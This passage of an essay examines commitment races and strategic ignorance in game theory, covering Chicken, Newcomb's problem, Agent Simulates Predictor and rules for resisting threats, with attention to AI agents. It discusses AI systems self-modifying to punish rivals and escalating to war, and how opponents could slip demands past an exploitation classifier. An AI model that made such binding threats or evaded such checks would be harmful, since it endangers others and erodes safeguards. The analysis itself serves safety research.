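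*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers agents whose interests partly conflict ("mixed-motive") and who influence each other without communicating or having any other causal contact. Bob is in this situation if he works out at home what Ann will have done, and she has already taken his reasoning into account.

In a comment on another study, Chan argued that cooperation between different models in such situations requires both good prediction and a willingness to cooperate. Others may exploit a model that cooperates because it assumes they reason as it does, and he mentions some evidence that GPT-5, released in 2025, is vulnerable to this. A model that predicts badly can lose by trusting an opponent it should have expected to defect. This is nearly the opposite of the danger facing Brams's omniscient driver, who loses because he predicts the other driver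 perfectly.

### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have given AI agents the choice that the Copenhagen responders had. Researchers have shown that opponents can exploit agents that adapt, but they haven't tested whether an agent would protect itself by openly refusing to learn about an opponent's commitments.

Researchers could test whether language models use ignorance strategically by having them play the open and secret versions of the demand game. A model that refused to look in the open version but looked in the secret one would be using ignorance strategically. If it refused in both, it might just be generally reluctant to look.

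The game would also have to be unfamiliar, because a model that recognised a standard bargaining game might repeat what it had read about the right strategy. The experimenters would then learn little about whether the model could work out for itself the value of not looking. Kimi reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma even though its prompts avoided terms such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect".

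## Can thinking longer do the same harm as looking?

Bob can work out what Ann has done with her steering wheel even if a blindfold keeps him from seeing it. Suppose Ann lets a computer program drive her car, and Bob has a copy of the program. If he runs the copy before the game and finds that her car will go straight, he is in the same position as if he had watched her bolt the wheel. Swerving gets him −1 and going straight gets him −10, so he swerves, even though Ann never sent him a message.

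The same thing can happen in the demand game. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program to claim part of the $10, and Ann's contains a single instruction, to claim $9. Bob's far more sophisticated program reads hers, works out that she will get $9 or nothing, and claims $1. Ann's program wins because it is so simple. It can't predict anything about Bob's program, which can easily predict what it will do.

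### Uncertainty that thought can remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. More thought can remove it, without any new observation. For example, most people can't tell at a glance whether 8,633 is prime, but they could work out that it isn't, because it equals 89 times 97. Bob has this kind of uncertainty when he has Ann's program but hasn't run it yet.

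Textbook decision theory usually ignores logical uncertainty by assuming that agents see every consequence of what they know. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that no real agent can do this. An agent therefore has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will do, before it makes any commitments.

The value of calculating depends on the same conditions as the value of looking. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Ann's program will go straight. If he doesn't run it, his best choice is to go straight, with an expected payoff of 0.45. If he runs it and Ann didn't foresee this, he can swerve when her program goes straight and go straight otherwise, which raises his expected payoff to 0.9. But if Ann knew in advance that he would run it, she will have picked a program that goes straight, so he swerves and gets −1.

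Thinking is harder to avoid than looking, however. Bob can plan his drive with his eyes covered, but he can't plan how to deal with Ann without thinking about her, and he may reach the unwelcome conclusion that he should give way. Ann can't see how far his thinking has got, so she has to judge from what she knows about his abilities whether he will do the calculation, get it right and give way. Programs that can read each other's code might be sure enough of that, though strangers on a road hardly ever could be.

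Even imperfect predictions can matter. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that an agent's choice can be logically connected to someone else's even though neither causes the other. This happens whenever others know something about how the agent decides and act on what they expect it to do. Their example is an AI system whose programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

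### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

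| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever that box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because agents who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right with probability p, agents who take one box get p × $1,000,000 on average, and agents who take both get $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Agents who take one box average more whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

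Gary Drescher gives an example in which the agent has a friend who can see into the closed box. If the agent asks which choice will leave it richer, the friend will say to take both boxes, whatever the closed one contains. An agent that reasons like the friend will take both, so a good predictor will have left the closed box empty. The agent can be drawn to this reasoning without knowing what is in the box, but knowing makes it much harder to resist.

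### A predictor that the agent can outthink

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent. In April 2010, Drescher proposed a version, now known as "Agent Simulates Predictor", in which the agent is more powerful. He said he had distilled it from prisoner's dilemma scenarios that others had already discussed, including Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory.

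In Drescher's version, the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows only what decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power it has. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor completely. The problem then unfolds as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. It now regards the prediction as certain, and so as the same whichever action it considers.
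3. With the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both.
4. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and its computing power, so it can work through steps 1 to 3 in outline without simulating anything. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
5. It leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent's simulation correctly showed that the predictor would leave the box empty, and the predictor correctly predicted the agent's choice.

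Suppose the agent is too weak to run the predictor's calculation, so it doesn't know what is in the closed box. It does know that the predictor understands how it makes decisions. If its decision theory treats its choice and the prediction as connected, it takes only the closed box. The predictor foresees this too, and the weak agent gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the strong agent.

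Drescher's strong agent was updateless, and theorists had designed such agents partly to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But the strong agent calculated the prediction instead of observing it, and a rule that an agent should stick to its policy whatever it observes doesn't automatically cover the results of its calculations.

The strong agent loses because of its foresight, as Brams's omniscient driver does, but here nobody is trying to exploit it, since the predictor has no stake in the money and makes no threat. As in the card game, it is enough that others expect the agent to know something and act on it.

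### Could the strong agent simply think less?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* outlined a theory under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract calculation it carries out. In the comments, he argued that a rational agent should never wish for a weaker computer or for less knowledge. It could leave the spare power idle, and it could act just as it would have done in ignorance. He took any such wish as a sign of a flaw in how the agent decides.

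The strong agent could skip the simulation and take one box, but it gets the million only if the predictor can tell in advance that it will do so. If running the simulation takes no effort and the agent decides afresh at every moment, it does better to run it and take both boxes, just as Bob does better to peek when nobody can catch him. The predictor will expect this, so the agent needs some feature, such as a weak computer, that limits its thinking or what it does with the results, and that the predictor can recognise from the outside.

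Some people who discussed Drescher's problem rejected it as ill-posed. One complaint was that it contradicts itself, because the predictor has to foresee the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. But the problem doesn't require the agent to be right about this. The prediction depends on how the agent decides, and the agent overlooks this once it has the result.

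A better complaint is that the problem rewards agents for how they think, not only for what they choose. In the ordinary version, anyone who can be relied on to take one box gets the million, whatever their reasoning. Drescher's predictor can follow high-level reasoning but not a long simulation, so an agent that simulated everything and then took one box for some obscure reason might still find the box empty. Chris Leong asks whether the problem is "fair" in a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. The complaint has some force for an agent whose only aim is to do well at this puzzle. It has less force for agents dealing with each other, because others do respond to how an agent thinks if that is all they can see.

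### What has been proposed since

Vladimir Slepnev turned Drescher's problem into one about mathematical proofs. In his model, the agent has more computing time than the predictor, so it can search through longer proofs. The predictor has stronger axioms, so it can be sure that whatever the agent proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If the closed box is full, the agent can prove this by working through the predictor's calculation, so it proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000, so it again takes both. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the closed box empty.

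The outcome is better if the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent now has the stronger axioms but less time, so it can't work through the predictor's search. It can still prove that the predictor will be right about it, and so that the closed box is full exactly when it takes one box. It finds no proof of $1,001,000, because none exists if its axioms are consistent. It then proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. Knowing how the contents of the box are connected to its choice helps this agent, whereas knowing the contents themselves hurt the agent in Slepnev's model.

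In a variant called the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if the program hasn't finished by then. An agent that insists on first finding a proof that one box is better can run out of time. If N is a large number with no pattern, such as one whose binary digits were chosen by coin flips, the predictor's program has to contain all its digits. Any proof about that program has to quote it, so the proof is at least as long as N written out. Searching through all the candidates of that length takes more than N steps. The search can succeed, however, if N is enormous but has a short description.

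Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, another post in LessWrong's collection, takes a more general approach. The agent thinks for a short time, then commits to a policy for how to use the results of any further thinking. If the predictor can follow that initial thinking, it can foresee that the agent will take one box, and the agent can afterwards simulate whatever it likes. The difficulty is choosing when to commit, since the agent may fix a foolish policy if it commits too early and may already have worked out the prediction if it waits too long.

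On the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop, basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. The theory is about agents for whom the world is too complicated to be fully described by any hypothesis they can consider. An agent that is part of the world it models is in this position, because it can't fit a complete model of that world in its own head. But the agent in the standard Newcomb's problem can't outthink the predictor, so a theory that solves that problem might still fail in Drescher's version.

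### Committing before thinking

If thinking about Ann can cost Bob as much as looking at her, he may want to bolt his wheel before he does either. Suppose there is a probability a that Ann has already bolted hers, whatever Bob does now. He has three options:

| | Ann has committed | Ann has not committed | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob commits blind** | −10 | +1 | 1 − 11a |
| **Bob looks openly** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
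| **Bob looks secretly, and commits if Ann hasn't** | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2a |

If Bob looks openly, he gets −1 in both cases, because an uncommitted Ann who knows that he is looking will bolt her wheel at once. Committing blind is worth 1 − 11a to him, so it is better than looking openly only if a is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If a is 5 per cent, committing blind is worth 0.45. If a is 30 per cent, it is worth −2.3, and he would do better to look openly and swerve.

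As before, looking secretly beats committing blind whenever a is above zero, so Bob has a reason to commit blind only if Ann would find out that he had investigated. If he investigates by thinking, she can find out only if she can predict how far he will get. People usually think in private, so most of them have a good reason to think before committing.

Kokotajlo is most worried about acausal bargaining, in which agents that can't communicate each work out what the other would do and adjust to it. Because an agent can't keep its thoughts private from anyone who can simulate it, he concludes that bluffing would be impossible and that agents would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. He thinks the problem matters more if this sort of bargaining turns out to be real.

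Bob also needs an estimate of *a*. He could improve it by thinking harder about Ann, but that is the kind of thinking he is trying to avoid. So he has to use the rough estimate he starts with to decide whether to commit blind.

Ann can do the same calculation, so the argument for blind commitment can't be good advice for everybody. If everybody followed it, a would be close to 1 and nearly every meeting would end in a crash.

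Suppose each driver decides privately at the start whether to bolt the wheel, and a driver who hasn't bolted can see whether the other has. If neither has, they play the ordinary game and expect −0.1 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bolts about 11 per cent of the time and expects about −0.2. They crash about twice in a hundred meetings, compared with once when neither can bolt the wheel. So the ability to commit makes both drivers worse off on average, though in this example the fear of a crash keeps them from being reckless.

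### When the other side thinks less too

In the 2009 discussion with Yudkowsky, Dai objected that an agent can't always improve its position by using less computing power. Its opponents' decisions might be correlated with its own, so they would think less as well. They might also distrust it because they couldn't simulate it. But an agent that simply lacked computing power, and was known to lack it, seemed to him to have the advantage of moving first. He asked why a good decision theory should let stupid agents win.

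His point about correlation changes the probability that Bob should use. If Ann reasons much as Bob does, his decision to commit blind is evidence that she has committed too. Suppose that before deciding, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Ann has bolted her wheel, but that he would raise this to 60 per cent if he bolted his own. Committing blind is worth 0.45 at 5 per cent and −5.6 at 60 per cent. A follower of causal decision theory would use 5 per cent, because Bob's choice doesn't affect what Ann has already done, while a follower of evidential decision theory would use 60 per cent and not bolt the wheel.

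Dai's remark might therefore offer a way out of a race to think as little as possible, but only for agents that reason alike and take this into account. It doesn't protect an agent against an opponent with a different design. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post who recalled the remark also disliked the idea that developers would have to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI system should think before committing.

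Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that stupid agents win. He found the idea of rational agents competing to be less intelligent odd, and pointed out that working out the logic of a simple game takes very little computing power. He argued that since both players want to move first, probably neither can. He had also asked for examples in which moving second isn't a disadvantage, and others gave some. In war, a general who can deduce the enemy's plan has an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other always wins. As with looking, whether more thought helps or harms a player depends on the game.

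### Too early and too late

Kokotajlo describes how an agent must balance the risk of committing too early and doing something foolish out of ignorance against the risk of committing too late and lacking a commitment when it needs one. He argues that each agent gains by committing earlier than would be best for all of them if they could coordinate.

In his example of committing too early, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One system counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both solutions are respectable theories of a fair bargain. Years later the systems meet and end up in an all-out war.

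The theories can clash, for example when Ann and Bob have 10 tonnes of grain to share. Ann can use all of it, but Bob can store only 5 tonnes. The Nash solution makes the product of their gains as large as possible, which gives them 5 tonnes each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ann gets 6⅔ tonnes and Bob gets 3⅓. If Ann has bound herself to accept no less than her Kalai-Smorodinsky share, and Bob no less than his Nash share, they need 11⅔ tonnes but have only 10. They might have settled the matter by talking for an hour beforehand, but now neither can back down.

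Kokotajlo uses the centipede game as an analogy for the pressure to commit early. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns either ending the game or passing. Ann moves first and can end the game by taking $4 and leaving Bob $1. Each pass doubles both amounts, and whoever ends the game takes the larger one, so if Ann passes, Bob can take $8 and leave her $2. If both players pass twice, the game ends with $64 for Ann and $16 for Bob.

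At the last turn, Bob would rather have $32 than $16, so he ends the game. Ann foresees this and ends it a turn earlier, to get $16 instead of $8. Bob foresees that and would end it before her, and so on back to the start, where Ann takes $4 and Bob gets $1. Kokotajlo compares passing to spending more time learning about the world and the other agents before committing. Everyone would gain if everyone did it, but each is tempted to stop just before the others do.

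The comparison leaves out the danger of both players acting at once, because players in the centipede game take turns and can't both grab the money. In Chicken, two drivers who both commit early crash, and the 11 per cent figure shows that this risk can deter them from committing early. The centipede game is a better model when a clash is only slightly worse than giving in, as in Schelling's exchange of letters.

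### Objections to the race

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that he had left out uncertainty about the future. A binding commitment gives up flexibility, which is very valuable to an agent that can't foresee what it will need. People are already reluctant to take oaths that they could break, and an agent that couldn't break its commitments should be far more hesitant. Kokotajlo replied that he had accounted for this loss of flexibility, since it is why committing too early is risky. He claims that agents will accept more of this risk than is good for them collectively.

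The loss of flexibility does make committing blind worthwhile in fewer cases. If it lowers Bob's payoff by 1, committing blind is worth −11a to him, which beats open looking only when a is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it lowers his payoff by 2 or more, he should never commit blind. How strong the objection is therefore depends on the size of this loss relative to what the agent stands to lose as a follower, which nobody has measured for AI systems.

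The same commenter thought the race was really for knowledge. An agent that can better predict the consequences of its commitments gives up less to make good ones, so it should beat agents that know less. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that more of it always means more power. Suppose an ignorant agent commits to a plan that benefits itself, and to war if anyone resists. Another agent that knows enough to foresee this, and gives in to such threats, will go along with the plan. The commenter is right that knowledge helps when commitments take skill to design, but an ignorant agent can still win against opponents that yield to crude ones, as Kokotajlo argued.

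Another commenter doubted that bargaining tricks matter much between agents of unequal strength, since the harm an agent can threaten limits how much it can influence its target. Kokotajlo accepted that raw power may be more useful than a bargaining advantage, and that one AI system might become so dominant on Earth that bargaining hardly mattered there. But he thought agents able to make commitments might still make them too early.

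In the post, Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so there is little reason to expect them among AI systems. He answers that AI systems could bind themselves and prove it more easily than people can, that some would be harder to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain them less. He adds that people do make such threats and get into such fights, especially where there is no government. These are reasons to think the human record may be a poor guide, but they don't show how often AI systems would threaten each other.

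*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, could protect itself by refusing to simulate others until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and no longer claimed that refusing to simulate was enough. The author kept only the more modest hope that the proposed method could prevent a disaster when two sides' commitments conflict slightly. Bob has the same problem if he bolts his wheel without thinking about Ann. She can no longer influence him through his thoughts, but she may have bolted her own wheel without thinking about him.

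The post's last objection is that an agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other arguments of the form "do it now, before it's too late", and so would be too gullible to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it, and he suggests looking for other arguments of this form that AI systems might fall for.

An agent could be caught by the argument for committing early without being gullible in general. Stopping to think is a good defence against most pressure to decide quickly. A shopper who hears that a price is good only today can go home and think it over, and the shop will usually still sell to her tomorrow. The argument for committing early is unusual because its premise is that stopping to think does the harm, and the payoffs in Chicken make that premise true for some values of a and some opponents.

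## Can an agent be too smart to threaten?

The argument for strategic ignorance assumes that the target best-responds. Suppose instead that Bob always goes straight when he sees a bolted wheel, even though they will crash, and that Ann knows this. Bolting her wheel would get her −10, so she doesn't bolt it. Bob can safely look at her car and reason about her, because nothing he learns will make him give way.

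The main reply to Kokotajlo's argument is that an agent can be too smart to threaten. A threat is worth making only if the target is likely to yield. A sufficiently intelligent agent would understand this and make sure that others expected it to refuse.

Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose Ann gains g from a successful threat and loses c from an unsuccessful one, both compared with making no threat. She loses on average if Bob refuses with a probability above g/(g + c). In Chicken, if both drivers would otherwise swerve and get 0, Ann gains 1 by bolting her wheel when Bob swerves and loses 10 when he doesn't. So Bob has to go straight slightly more than one time in eleven for her to lose on average.

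Bob must also give Ann a reason to swerve. If he sees her swerve, his best response is to go straight, which gets her −1. She would rather go straight herself, which gets her about 0 against a driver who refuses to swerve one time in eleven. She will swerve only if she trusts him to swerve as well and forgo the +1. If both swerve, each gets 0, slightly more than the −0.1 that two randomising drivers can each expect.

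### Parfit's desert island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who never do what they believe will be worse for them, and whose dispositions others can see. He thought each of them would probably do best to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer, someone who keeps his promises and never gives in to threats, even when this is worse for him.

Parfit calls a declared intention a threat if carrying it out would hurt both sides, and a warning if it would hurt only the other side. A threat-ignorer can still take warnings seriously. For example, a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is usually giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan.

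In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb that could blow it up. He becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to explode the bomb. His only constraint is that he must leave his slave a life worth living. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. But if the slave visibly becomes a threat-ignorer, the master would have to carry out any further threat and blow himself up, so he has every reason to stop making threats.

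Then, by bad luck, the master forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses and they die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut. The advantages of having a disposition, or of believing that it is rational to act on it, don't make every act that follows from it rational.

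The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. MacIntosh (2022) explains that under the standard theory, an act is rational only if the act itself advances the aim of rationality, which many philosophers take to be satisfying one's desires. Gauthier thought the correct theory was the one that would best advance that aim if people followed it.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) challenges several versions of Gauthier's view. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He accepted that the slave, who is disposed to ignore threats, should therefore refuse and die. He later added that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life better, and a slave about to be killed for refusing seems to have no such reason. Parfit then changed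 the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed and will free him if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the slave should refuse and die, even though the disposition is no longer of any use to him.

Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be beneficial at the moment of acting. That would allow the slave to hand over the coconut. But it would also allow people to break any promise they could break quickly and secretly, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational.

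Both philosophers agree that the slave should become a threat-ignorer if he can. Understanding how threats work isn't enough to protect a best-responder, because it will still hand over the coconut once a threat is certain to be carried out. It has to become a different kind of agent beforehand, which is itself a commitment. Parfit notes that the master had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change. If the master had already bound himself to ignore it, changing would have been fatal to the slave. The slave therefore had to act first, just as Bob had to put on his blindfold before Ann bolted her wheel.

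The slave could also have refused much less often. If the coconut is worth a millionth as much to the master as his own life, refusing slightly more than one time in a million is enough to make the threat unprofitable. The slave would then almost certainly have survived the master's mistake. But this policy is hard to prove, because a person who refuses one time in a million looks just like one who never refuses.

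### Yudkowsky's rule

An agent that ignores threats also needs a way to deal with people who sincerely disagree with it about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

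Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents that can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One of them offers to cooperate in only three rounds, which would give it 14 and the other agent 9. A best-responder accepts, since 9 is more than 8, and this gives everyone a reason to make it the same offer. Yudkowsky's agent refuses. But if the other agent sincerely thinks it should get 13 and Yudkowsky's agent 11, Yudkowsky's agent can accept a compromise in which the other gets 11 and it gets 10. Both do better than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it would get if both always cooperated, so it has no reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness.

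When two people are dividing $10, refusing at random has the same effect on average. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky said that if $5 were fair and someone demanded $6, he would agree with slightly less than 5/6 probability. More generally, if Ann demands d dollars, where d is above 5, Bob accepts with probability just under 5/d. Her expected payoff is d times this probability, so any such demand earns her slightly less than $5 on average.

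| Ann demands | Chance that Bob agrees (just under) | Ann expects (just under) | Bob expects (about) | Bob gets if he always yields | Chance that talks fail (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $4 | 1/6 |
| **$8** | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $2 | 3/8 |
| **$9** | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $1 | 4/9 |

The rule makes honest disagreements less destructive. In the earlier grain example, Ann claimed 6⅔ of the 10 tonnes and Bob claimed 5. If both refuse to lower their claims, they are certain to get nothing. If Bob follows Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts her claim almost three times in four.

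Some people already bargain roughly like this, though probably without calculating it. In the Copenhagen demand game, where an even split was 50 points, the rule would make responders clash with claims of 65, 70 and 75 points about 23, 29 and 33 per cent of the time. They actually did so 22, 32 and 35 per cent of the time. But they clashed with claims of 80 points 70 per cent of the time, far more than the 38 per cent the rule implies.

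### Who pays when the demander won't adjust

If Ann responds to incentives, she asks for $5 and Bob never has to refuse. If she demands $9 regardless, his refusals cost him 44 cents and her $4 on average, compared with his always yielding. But compared with an even split, Bob bears nearly the whole cost of the failed talks, because he loses $4.44 while Ann still expects nearly $5.

How well the rule deters Ann depends on whom else she might meet. Suppose a share x of people always yield, and the rest refuse often enough to leave her with 5 − e dollars on average. Demanding $9 earns her 9x + (5 − e)(1 − x), which is more than $5 whenever x is above e/(4 + e). If e is 10 cents, she should demand $9 even if only 3 per cent of people always yield. If e is $1, the threshold is 20 per cent, and if everyone else always refuses, it is about 56 per cent. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments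 under his 2013 post, saying that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make unfair demands worthwhile.

A steeper penalty also costs the refuser more. Reducing Ann's expected payoff from $5 to $4 costs Bob another 11 cents if she demands $9 and 67 cents if she demands $6.

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the same post, suggested dropping the penalty and giving each side what the other considers its fair share. If Ann thinks she should get $6 and Bob thinks they should get $5 each, she gets $5, he gets $4, and they throw away a dollar. This wastes less than random refusals. But another commenter objected that Ann gets $5 whatever she says is fair, so she could reduce Bob's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything. Even a tiny penalty would give her a reason not to do this.

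Ann may also try to look like something that can't respond to incentives, for example by sending a clerk who has no authority to negotiate. Bob may then treat her threat like a boulder that has rolled into the road. A driver should swerve for the boulder, because refusing to swerve won't discourage boulders. Defenders of Yudkowsky's approach reply that Bob should ask how the boulder got there. If someone rolled it into the road because drivers swerve, swerving encourages people to roll more. Bob must therefore know the history of his situation, and if he gets it wrong, he may crash into a boulder that nobody put there. He must also care about that history, whereas Kokotajlo's narrow consequentialist looks only at the options it has now.

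### Why should the demander be the one to adjust?

Martín Soto objected that Ann can use Yudkowsky's reasoning against Bob. Suppose she thinks her fair share is $7, and she demands $7 from anyone who will readily agree and $9 from anyone who follows Yudkowsky's rule with $5 as the fair share. Bob expects 56 cents if he keeps his rule, and gets $3 if he drops it and accepts her idea of fairness. Ann's policy rewards him for changing his rule, just as his rule was supposed to reward her for changing her demand. Punishing him costs her almost nothing, because his rule leaves her with just under $5 whether she demands $7 or $9.

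Yudkowsky replied that capable agents won't bargain as if the more sophisticated reasoner gets the $9. He expects them to play in a way that gives an opponent nothing for being more sophisticated than they are. If an opponent insisted on bargaining as if sophistication won the $9, Yudkowsky would refuse any offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could have such a policy, but asked why most would. He regarded the principle that nobody should gain by outguessing others as another idea of fairness that not every agent must share. A young AI system that expects most others to predict it and then give way has a reason to be stubborn.

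DiGiovanni (2023) develops the objection further in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that the "Fair Policy", which is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness, solves the problem only if nearly all powerful agents adopt it or the rest choose their demands in response to it. Bob made his policy independent of Ann's to avoid exploitation. She has the same reason to make hers independent of his, so he can't be confident that she will adjust.

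DiGiovanni also doubts that intelligence will lead all agents to the same policy. A bargaining method works only against particular opponents, and agents may differ in which opponents they have met or expect to meet. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still disagree about which evidence matters or how to model the situation. Agents may also have to bargain before they are very capable.

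Yudkowsky based his optimism partly on the one-round prisoner's dilemma. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect, and he suggested treating commitment races with the same suspicion. DiGiovanni answers that the two problems differ because both sides in the prisoner's dilemma can agree that mutual cooperation is the outcome to aim for, and programs that read each other's code can make their cooperation conditional on the other's. In Chicken and the $10 game, each side prefers a different efficient outcome, and being able to carry out an agreement doesn't settle which one to choose.

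Updateless agents can have the same problem. If Ann and Bob each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are back in simultaneous Chicken. Each has a reason to go straight if they expected at the outset that the other would probably swerve. Both may have expected this, so both may go straight.

Yudkowsky's 2013 post also describes a gentler procedure, in which each side makes a series of offers that are increasingly unfair to itself and slightly worse for the other, until they can agree. DiGiovanni thinks this has some good properties, but an agent might refuse to take part. He imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, will back down to avoid a damaging fight. If Clippy joins the procedure, a fight becomes less likely, so Friendly may feel safe demanding more, and Clippy therefore stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but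 it would be hard to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

DiGiovanni still doesn't expect extreme demands to be normal, because more kinds of agents will accept an even split. He also thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed. The threshold in the $10 game suggests why Ann's beliefs matter so much. She should ask for $5 if she thinks that nearly everyone follows Yudkowsky's rule with a steep penalty. But if she thinks that most people yield, she should demand $9, even from Bob, unless she can tell that he is different.

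### From a rule to a theory

Wei Dai said he had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Dai thought another possible answer was that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, to rule out proposals he thought naive.

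The $10 game avoids much of the difficulty because both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other, and an even split is an obvious standard of fairness. But utilities, the numbers that represent how much an agent values different outcomes, have no natural common scale. Doubling all of Bob's numbers wouldn't change any of his choices, but it would change what counted as an equal split of utility. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and considers how an agent should use it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, formalises the idea and generalises it to games with any number of players. It gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. This makes the rule more precise, but it doesn't explain how to choose the fair sets, and different players' sets may be incompatible.

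Bob also needs to know Ann's payoffs to work out how often to refuse. He will refuse too rarely to deter her if he overestimates how much a failed threat would hurt her, and he will cause more failures than necessary if he underestimates it. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, he could always refuse, but then he may mistake warnings for threats and lose his house to the bank.

### An agent that recognises exploitation

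Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Yudkowsky said about rational agents. He pointed out that he had claimed only that consequentialists in his narrow sense get into commitment races, and that Yudkowsky's reasoning wasn't consequentialist in that sense. He was less sure that the AI systems people build will reason as Yudkowsky described.

Kokotajlo suggested a design that might not need a complete theory of bargaining. The agent maximises its expected payoff as usual, but it also has a classifier that judges whether a situation counts as exploitation. While deciding what to do, the agent applies the classifier to the situations it imagines and rejects any action that the classifier flags too strongly. Another version gives exploitation an enormous negative value. Kokotajlo suspected the two versions might be equivalent.

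An opponent could look for a demand that ought to count as exploitation but gets past the classifier. For example, if the classifier rejects only explicit threats, an opponent might present the same demand as a fee. An opponent that can simulate the agent could try millions of variations. Kokotajlo proposed that the classifier should also reject anything that looks like the result of such a search, which would leave the agent exposed mainly to simulations it didn't know about. The agent could revise the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, as long as it also applied the classifier to that reasoning. Otherwise an opponent might persuade it to weaken the classifier. The classifier also has to avoid rejecting too many reasonable offers.

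Even a perfect classifier wouldn't guarantee good outcomes. Exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, which is why nobody can exploit a rock, as Kokotajlo noted. But others can still harm an agent that doesn't give in if they committed themselves before they knew it would refuse. A best-responder deciding whether to install the classifier would have to estimate how many such opponents it will meet. If it will meet enough of them, it may do better without any defence.

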